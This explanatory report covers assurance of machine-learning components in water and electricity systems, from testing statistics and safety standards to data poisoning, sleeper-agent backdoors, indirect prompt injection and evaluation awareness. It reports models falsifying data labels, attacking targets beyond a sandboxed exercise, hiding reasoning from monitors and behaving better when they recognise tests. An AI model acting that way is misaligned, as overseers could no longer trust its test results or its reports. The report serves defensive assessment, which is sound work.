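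### From a requirement to a test

Lundteigen's course notes for engineers, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, draw the usual process as a V. Engineers turn a requirement into an architecture, then a detailed design, then code as they move down the left side, and test the smallest pieces first and the whole system last as they move up the right. In her example, prepared with help from the AI assistant Copilot, software must shut down a reactor when the pressure is too high. The detailed design identifies the pressure sensor and the shut-off valve by node, rack, card and channel, so an auditor can trace the requirement to a single terminal in a cabinet.

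To write requirements for a component, somebody must be able to state in advance what it should do. The water company can require that water leaving the works contain at least 0.3 mg/L of chlorine, but it needs a model because it can't write down the right dose for every combination of flow, temperature and cloudiness. The training data and the penalty for errors take the place of a written specification.

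ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), treats the missing specification as a significant problem for testing. In one of its examples, a car must detect every pedestrian, so somebody would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Narrower tasks are easier to specify. For example, some standards for sensors that detect people require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply this requirement to any software, learned or not.

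Traceability links each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it, which assumes that engineers can separate the code for one requirement from the rest. In the company's old dosing rule, an auditor can point to the line that raises the pump rate when chlorine is low. No particular weight in the model deals with cold water. If the model under-doses during storms, engineers can add 500 storm records to the training data, but retraining may alter every weight and so change the doses in a dry August too. They can still trace the storm requirement to the storm records and then to the storm test results, but nobody can point to the part of the model that connects the records to the results.

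Review depends on an expert being able to find mistakes by reading the component. The dosing model is ordinary code that multiplies and adds, plus a file of perhaps 5,000 weights. According to TR 5469, coding standards and automated analysis work on the software libraries that run a model but are much harder to apply to the model itself. A reviewer could find a bug in the multiplication but couldn't tell a bad weight from a good one by reading them. Simplifying the network helps, though even a simplified one usually has too many weights for anyone to know what each contributes to meeting a requirement.

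Test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. For software with demanding safety requirements, the target may be to run every statement and take every branch. This target makes sense if the program has a branch for each case its programmers thought of, because a branch that no test has reached is then a case that no one has checked. A neural network doesn't typically have such branches, because every input goes through the same multiplications. One test of the dosing model on a mild day in May could run nearly all of its code without showing how the model behaves in January.

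Testers of ordinary software also use its structure to choose their tests. If a program treats all temperatures below 5°C alike, one test at 3°C can represent the whole group, and a few more can check the boundary. A neural network may have no such boundary, or hundreds in unexpected places. The most dependable option left is to run the network on a large sample of realistic situations and count the failures.

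### What a clean run is worth

Suppose the model has a probability *p* of failing in a situation drawn at random from real use, where failing means asking for a dose low enough to make the controller close the outlet. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became implausible, and take 5 per cent as the cut-off:

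$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component passes all *n* tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

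The model sets a dose every ten minutes, so it would set 30,000 in about seven months. But the formula requires independent tests, and the water at 10.10 is nearly the same as at 10.00. If conditions change appreciably only twice a day, 30,000 independent situations would take 41 years. Ten years of old records contain 525,600 doses but only 7,300 half-days. If the engineers train the model on half of those half-days and test it on the other 3,650, finding no failures would show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,200. At two situations a day, that still allows a bad half-day every 20 months.

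The bound for difficult conditions is much weaker. If storms make up 2 per cent of the half-days, the test set contains 73 of them, and a perfect score shows only that the model fails in fewer than about 1 storm in 24. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur, so that their share of the data reflects the risk. The company should do this, but its records contain only 146 storms, and it needs some of them for training.

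None of this is unique to AI, as two papers from 1993 show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

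Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same result by a different argument. An observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones show up first and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system they examined, it took nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long.

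Butler and Finelli found one exception for slow systems, where testers can measure even very high reliability if they can run the tests much faster than real time. The dosing model partly qualifies. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the company can run 30,000 in 50 minutes, but someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. The records show what happened after the dose an operator chose, not what would have happened after the model's dose. The company therefore needs a simulation of its own water chemistry, and any error in the simulation carries over into the result.

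By itself, the 3/*n* limit is therefore a poor argument for preferring ordinary software. But engineers have other reasons to trust a ten-line dosing rule, because they can specify, trace and read it. Littlewood and Strigini thought that people overrated such reasons in complex software, and they recommended simple designs and small changes to trusted designs. A large learned component is not simple, and it is usually not a small change to a trusted design.

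### Inputs of a kind nobody tested

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives in use. At the treatment works, it might come from ash in the river after a wildfire or from a replacement sensor that reads slightly high.

Let *s* be the share of real inputs that are of a kind nobody tested. The tests support the 3/*n* bound on the remaining 1 − *s*. They provide no evidence about the rest, so a cautious assessor has to allow for failure on all of it. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes

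$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s$$

With *s* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 30,000, the bound is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. With one unfamiliar input in a thousand, the bound is therefore eleven times higher than it would be with none. More tests on familiar inputs barely lower it, because it can't fall below *s* however large *n* becomes.

Assuming that the model fails on every unfamiliar input is pessimistic. If it gave acceptable answers to nine out of ten of them, the bound would be about 0.0002. That success rate is a reasonable guess for a model whose doses change smoothly with its inputs, but the tests provide no evidence for it. According to TR 5469, an acceptable answer to an unfamiliar input relies on "untested generalization properties".

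The company could try to show that *s* is small. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 3,000 independent situations from live operation, all of a familiar kind, to show that *s* is below 0.1 per cent. At two a day, that takes four years. Somebody also has to decide what counts as familiar. Unfamiliar inputs tend to arrive together, so for the dosing model, one in a thousand would probably mean half a day of ash about every 16 months rather than one odd reading a week.

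In concept drift, the inputs look familiar but the right answer has changed. For example, if the company switched to a weaker chlorine solution without recalibrating the pump, a request for 1.0 mg/L would deliver only 0.8 mg/L, even though the water's flow, temperature and cloudiness looked the same as last year.

Ordinary software is also sensitive to its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another. But an engineer who hears about the wildfire can work out how the old dosing rule will handle ash in the water by reading it, whereas she has to run the model to find out.

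An attacker creates a more serious problem. A failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

The failure probability *p* is the average of *f*(*x*) weighted by *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. Testing estimates *p* for inputs as they occur naturally. An attacker who can forge the sensor readings can choose how often each input occurs. If the model fails on a combination of readings that occurs naturally once a century, that failure adds almost nothing to *p*, but the attacker can send the combination every ten minutes.

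A regulator can use the average failure rate to estimate roughly how long a crude search for a failure would take. If one input in a million makes the model fail, someone with a copy of the model who tries ten random inputs a second will take about 28 hours on average to find one. A cleverer search would probably be faster. Regulation 10 covers attacks as well as accidents, so a low failure rate in ordinary conditions isn't enough on its own to satisfy it.

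### Four replies at the treatment works

Engineers who use learned components know that testing has these limits, and many would say that nobody should rely on the model's own failure rate. The water company could instead put simple limits around the model, monitor its inputs, restrict when it operates, or prove some of its properties mathematically.

For dosing, simple limits help the most. The controller's main rule depends on only two numbers, the dose the model requests and the last dose applied. If requests range from 0 to 99.99 mg/L and the last dose from 0.80 to 1.80 mg/L, both in steps of 0.01, there are about a million combinations. Engineers can test all of them in under 20 minutes at a thousand per second, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply when every case is tested. By contrast, a model with six inputs that can each take 1,000 values has 10<sup>18</sup> combinations.

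The chlorine analyser also makes modest evidence about the model more useful. With 730 half-days in a year, the bound of 0.0011 means at most 0.8 episodes of serious under-dosing a year. If the analyser and outlet valve fail to act one time in 100, badly treated water gets out at most about once in 125 years. Without them, it could get out as often as every 15 months.

That multiplication assumes that the model and the analyser fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. The analyser measures chlorine instead of predicting how much the water will need, so it should fail alongside the model less often than a second model would. But silt from one storm could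 cause the model to make a wrong prediction and foul the analyser at the same time, so the company should check the analyser in dirty water.

TR 5469 adds that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it just copies the limiter and is no longer worth having. Simple limits also suit slow-changing plant poorly, because the danger depends on the state of the whole system as well as the latest command. In dosing, for example, the water in the tank reflects doses from up to half an hour ago. For more complicated plant, engineers can use control theory to work out whether the system can still return to a safe state, and switch to a conventional controller while it still can.

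An input monitor deals with distribution shift more directly. It compares each set of readings with the training data and hands control back to the old rule when the readings look unfamiliar. If it catches a share *c* of the unfamiliar inputs, the last term in the bound falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *c*). With *c* at 90 per cent, the bound falls from 0.0011 to 0.0002.

The simplest monitor checks each reading against the highest and lowest values in the training data. It would miss a winter storm if the data contained cold days and cloudy water but never both at once. Checking combinations is feasible with six inputs but much harder with thousands. The company also needs evidence for *c*, which it could get by removing some past episodes from the training data and seeing whether the monitor flags them. Even if it caught 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could be about 10 per cent, and the next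 surprise may not resemble any of those episodes. The monitor would also miss the weaker chlorine, because the readings it checks would look normal at first.

Restricting the operating range reduces *s*. The company could use the model only when the river is between 4 and 18°C, the flow is normal and the water is fairly clear, and use the old rule the rest of the time. For dosing, this costs little, because if the model is off for 5 per cent of the year, the company loses roughly 5 per cent of the saving. But engineers can define the range only in terms of what the works measures. If the works has no ammonia sensor, ammonia from a farm spill upstream could use up much of the chlorine while every reading was inside the range.

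Formal verification comes closest to replacing the missing review. It uses mathematics to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested or that an attacker picks. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). For any given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can easily check. A network with 40 such units has up to 2<sup>40</sup> patterns, about a trillion, but a good program can rule out large groups of them at once.

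The company might prove, for example, that the model always requests at least 1.2 mg/L when the water is colder than 8°C and very cloudy. The technology for this exists. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 units. Tools in the annual VNN-COMP competition have since handled image classifiers with millions of weights, though mostly for the much narrower property that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change its label.

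TR 5469 describes formal verification as possible to some extent but hardly possible for a whole AI system, and guarantees of robustness as difficult to scale to large networks. The company would also have to know which properties to prove, and the specification that would define them is missing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description, not to the product in the real world. A proof could show that the model always requests 1.2 mg/L in those conditions, but not that 1.2 mg/L is enough.

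The replies are much weaker for the language model that the electricity network company rents from the California developer. An engineer can type any description of a fault, so nobody can list the range of inputs or say with much confidence which ones are unfamiliar. The output is written advice, so the company can't set a numerical limit on it. The company could use a conventional interlock, a device that blocks unsafe switching no matter who orders it. That would protect against some bad advice, but not if the model told the engineer to change nothing when she should have acted.

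### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the higher levels call for more reliability and stricter methods. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

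The current edition, from 2010, probably doesn't rule out AI for everything important, although some engineers believe it does. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. This claim is probably based on the entry that TR 5469 lists as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which seems to be about using AI to correct faults in a system, not about every use of a neural network. Lundteigen also explains that a company may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it justifies the choice. But the entry predates most modern machine learning, so it is a weak basis for either approving or rejecting a dosing model.

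TR 5469 offers a more useful classification. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether anyone has methods for assuring it:

| Class | What engineers can do | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Apply the existing safety standards | The code library that multiplies the dosing model's weights |
| II | Apply the existing standards in part, and fill the gap with extra methods | The dosing model |
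| III | No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently | A large language model that operates switches on the electricity grid |

It then grades AI by how close it is to the safety function. At the top level, the AI can make decisions within the safety function. At level C, it is outside the function but can affect it, for instance by triggering the protection more often. The dosing model seems to belong at this level, because a bad model would make the analyser close the outlet more often. At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function, and the existing standards apply whatever its class. Moving a system from C to D can therefore help a company more than years of testing. But the controller's existence alone wouldn't justify claiming level D.

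The next edition of IEC 61508 will build on these classes. BSI, the UK's national standards body, gives a draft scope under which the standard applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It includes no such route for class III. TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and sets requirements where TR 5469 mostly describes options.

Neither TS 22440 nor the new IEC 61508 was ready for the company to use by mid-2026. The record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the part of TS 22440 containing worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April. Part 2 of IEC 61508 reached the final-draft stage on 29 May, according to the project record for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*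 gives early 2027 as the expected date for the full edition.

For a cybersecurity regulator, the larger gap is that these are safety standards. The new edition covers malicious action in hazard and risk analysis, but otherwise IEC refers engineers to separate security standards. According to BSI, TS 22440 will include only general considerations on how security threats affect an AI system's safety. A company could meet both documents in full and still have shown very little about how its system responds when an attacker forges sensor readings.

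The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of a written argument for the system's safety case. At the treatment works, the engineers would first set out how the model could contribute to harm, mainly by under-dosing. Second, they would turn that into requirements for the model, such as a maximum error in each kind of weather and tolerance of a slightly faulty sensor. Third, they would show that the training data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Fourth, they would justify the model's design and training. Fifth, they would test the model against the requirements on data that its developers hadn't used, with formal verification where practical. Finally, they would check the model inside the real system, including the controller and the fallback to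 the old rule.

AMLAS restores part of the link between requirement and test. An assessor could ask why the training data contains only 73 storms, and the company would have to answer in writing. That fits the CAF's reliance on expert judgement. But AMLAS doesn't set a passing score, and careful development supports only a limited claim about the result. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A team whose last ten models all met their targets could therefore claim about a 92 per cent chance for the eleventh, but the water company has built only one model and can't claim that much.

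## Hidden behaviour and hostile inputs

Random testing and AMLAS mostly address accidental failures. A security regulator must also consider people who tamper with a model's training or feed it hostile text, and models that behave better in tests than in use. In ordinary software, engineers have established ways to handle these problems: they read the code for hidden functions, keep commands separate from data, and assume that a product will behave after installation as it did under test. All three depend on someone being able to see how the component works.

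### Functions that no reviewer can read

A backdoor in ordinary software is a function its author has hidden, such as a line of code that admits anyone who types a certain password. A reviewer may need weeks to find the line but can then see what it does. The CAF's outcome on software (A4.b) relies on this when it calls for suppliers to analyse their code.

A learned component can have a backdoor without any such line. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in the training data that link an unusual input (the trigger) to an unwanted output. Training fits the weights to these examples too, and the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A disloyal data scientist at the water company could do this to the dosing model, and a reviewer who opened the file of 5,000 weights would see nothing odd. The controller and the chlorine analyser would limit the harm.

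Frontier developers train on text from the public web, which strangers can edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models got more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce harmless gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

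The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that data, as previously assumed, it would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage that uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result, and the model's scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

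Blind testing is unlikely to find a trigger. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Near misses would give the tester few hints, because Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly left the model's behaviour unchanged. Someone who has the weights can use better search methods, but an operator that rents the model through an API does not have them.

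The study is limited because models of 13 billion weights are small by current standards and gibberish is simple to teach. The team did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one kind of backdoor. The results remove a reason to think that large models are safe from poisoning, but they don't show that anyone has planted a working backdoor in a commercial model.

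### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known evidence on whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. They built "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that stay dormant until a trigger appears, and then put them through standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive every method they tried, including adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer but kept the backdoor.

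Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive, partly because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the main stage of training. In a similar experiment, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to give the model o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then train it to follow written rules against covert action (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). This training largely suppressed the goal, but with more probing the researchers still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it.

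A developer's statement that it has safety-trained a model is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour. The developer can add evidence about where the data and the model came from. The water company can do this well, because its training records come from its own sensors and staff can compare them with the original logs. A frontier developer would be looking for 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million of similar length, even if its model were only as large as the biggest in the study. Screening the data also can't rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

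A digital signature on the model file can prove that the weights on the operator's server are the ones the developer released, which rules out a swap or tampering on the way. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because a developer who is unaware of the poisoning will sign the compromised model.

### When data can give orders

Suppose the electricity network company builds an agent on the California developer's model. The agent reads emails from contractors about faults and updates the repair list. One email contains an instruction to mark a different fault as repaired. The model receives the company's instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the email. This is prompt injection, and security researchers call this version indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and only writes something that it will later read.

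Web developers faced a similar-looking problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the field separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. The attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, according to David C, a technical director at the NCSC, which published his *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

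He argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label outside text as data, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures help, but they are all attempts to add a distinction between commands and data that the underlying technology lacks.

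He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker doesn't have. Engineers can usually fix the classic kind, but he thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks on a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use for a language model. He is discussing current models, and he sees only a "good chance" that nobody will find a complete fix. OpenAI also conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

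### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To win, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message, so a network engineer who read only that message would not notice. The attackers could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit for single-step attacks of this kind.

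A real attacker can keep trying, so later measurements count several attempts at each scenario:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
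| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, as OpenAI reports it | Not given | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, as OpenAI reports it | Not given | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |

The figures come from VentureBeat, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, probably because the two reports used different sets of attacks. A buyer therefore can't safely compare Opus 5's 2.0 per cent with Astra's 8.5 per cent. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that the big developers published measures too different to compare, and that Google published none for prompt injection.

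If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* at 3.1 per cent and *k* at 15, the formula gives 38 per cent, but testers measured 20 per cent. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, it gives almost 100 per cent after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent. This is probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts. The network company therefore can't learn much from the average until it knows which kind of scenario its own repair-list agent resembles.

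Defences have clearly improved. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, but it performed far better than what operators could buy a year earlier.

Attackers improve too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested seven models against automated attackers of increasing ability. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in all 100 scenarios when the attacker ran on one of three weaker models. Against the strongest attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 by the end of the test. Three leading open-weight models resisted in one scenario each.

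These numbers probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and they asked for harmless actions, which a model might perform more readily than dangerous ones. But the result for Argon matters for assurance because the same model got both the perfect score and the poor one. A certificate based on the weaker attackers would have been out of date as soon as a better attacker existed.

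An attack can also do damage without taking control of the agent. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), attackers compromised 8.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, compared with 19.6 per cent on average. But under attack, the model's success rate on its assigned task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent. An operator of essential services has a duty to keep the service running, so an agent that resists a hostile email but then fails to log a real fault is still a problem.

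Defences outside the model seem to last better than those inside it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups for keeping secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it held, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a secret is an easy case, because code can search an answer for a known secret but can't so easily tell a bad repair decision from a good one.

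*AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defences and a wider range of tasks. A purpose-built detector that had stopped every fixed attack let through 28 per cent of attacks once they adapted to it. Some defences that restrict the whole system still gave protection, but it is uncertain how much. In June, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) said it was unknown whether rule-based monitors of an agent's actions would hold up against a strong attacker who adapts to them.

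### From patching to limiting damage

When a vendor patches a flaw in ordinary software, that flaw stops working for everybody, however many times they try it. A developer that trains a model to resist one hostile sentence has usually made similar sentences less effective too, but there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. The operator is left with a rate. Its expected yearly loss is roughly

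$$\text{loss} = n \times p \times d$$

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds and *d* the damage from a success. A true patch makes *p* zero, and then *n* and *d* no longer matter. Without one, suppose the network company gets 200 hostile emails a year, 2 per cent of them work, and each success costs £5,000 in missed repairs. It loses £20,000 a year on average. The developer might cut *p* tenfold, but the attacker can cancel the improvement by sending ten times as many emails. The attacker has much less influence over *d*. If the agent can only open new fault reports, and a bogus report wastes £50 of somebody's time, the original 200 emails cost £200.

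This fits awkwardly with the CAF's outcome on vulnerability management (B4.d). An organisation gets "not achieved" if it leaves publicly known, externally exposed flaws open. On a literal reading, any operator whose language model reads outside email would get that grade permanently. An assessor could avoid this by accepting tight limits on the agent as a compensating measure, which the NCSC's grading rules allow. The assessor would then be grading the damage an attack could do, and patch dates would be largely irrelevant.

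### When a model recognises the test

Ordinary products can also detect a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software recognised laboratory conditions. But engineers had written that software, and investigators could find the code responsible. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

The main evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers search those steps for remarks about being tested. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model from a single training run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0 per cent in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one.

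In the same study, training against covert behaviour cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations, while its mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The researchers altered o3's reasoning about evaluation in controlled comparisons and found that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests.

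Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If testers observe misbehaviour at rate *r*, the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is

$$m = \frac{r}{1-a}$$

If *a* is one half, the true rate is only double the measured rate, which a cautious assessor could accept. If *a* is 95 per cent, the true rate is 20 times the measured rate. Remarks in the chain of thought give only a rough estimate of *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. In June 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's awareness of evaluations as significant and "not always verbalized". A month earlier, it had noted "concerning hints" of the same thing in Opus 4.8, though with only modest effects on behaviour.

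The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

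A model that recognises it is being tested can produce misleadingly bad results as well as misleadingly good ones. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that everything was simulated. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, which the institute was still investigating. But an operator couldn't rely on that belief being correct, because other developers' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

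One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools, and used another model to flag misconduct. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of these cases, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

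The network company could likewise replay last year's fault reports, and it should probably trust the result more than any general benchmark. The replay would still miss a rare trigger and would cover only the kinds of work the company already has on file.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to replace the missing code review by studying the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. A common method is to record those numbers, *h*, for many inputs that involve some concept and many that don't, and subtract the averages:

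$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If *v* captures the concept "this is a test", researchers can measure how strongly a new input activates it. They can also subtract the *v* component while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic ran a version of the second experiment on Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two explanations, and the experiment didn't show which is right. The model might behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or it might use suspicion of a test to help it spot harmful requests, which would work in real use too.

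These methods have found things that the chain of thought alone might not reveal. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions to complete a user's task, its internal activity represented those actions as transgressive. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, a second-hand account, reports that another Anthropic tool found signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real sessions. If that is accurate, the gap makes benchmark scores poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

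An assessor can use interpretability findings to support "not achieved" much more easily than "achieved". A positive result is a solid reason to withhold a grade, but a negative result means only that researchers didn't find the concepts they looked for, using tools whose miss rate nobody has established. Interpretability also requires access to the model's weights, so the network company would have to rely on the developer's account.

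Reading the chain of thought takes less expertise, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote less and occasionally escaped detection as a result.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

The network company can protect its repair list without solving any of this. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a language model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A contractor can open a fault report and add to her own reports, but she can't close anyone else's. While her email is in the agent's input, an ordinary program between the agent and the list accepts only those two actions. Engineers can read and test that program,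 and the rule works equally well against a hostile email, a hidden trigger or a model that behaves worse after testing.

But the agent can then no longer spot and close duplicate fault reports from different contractors, which may be the job the company bought it for.

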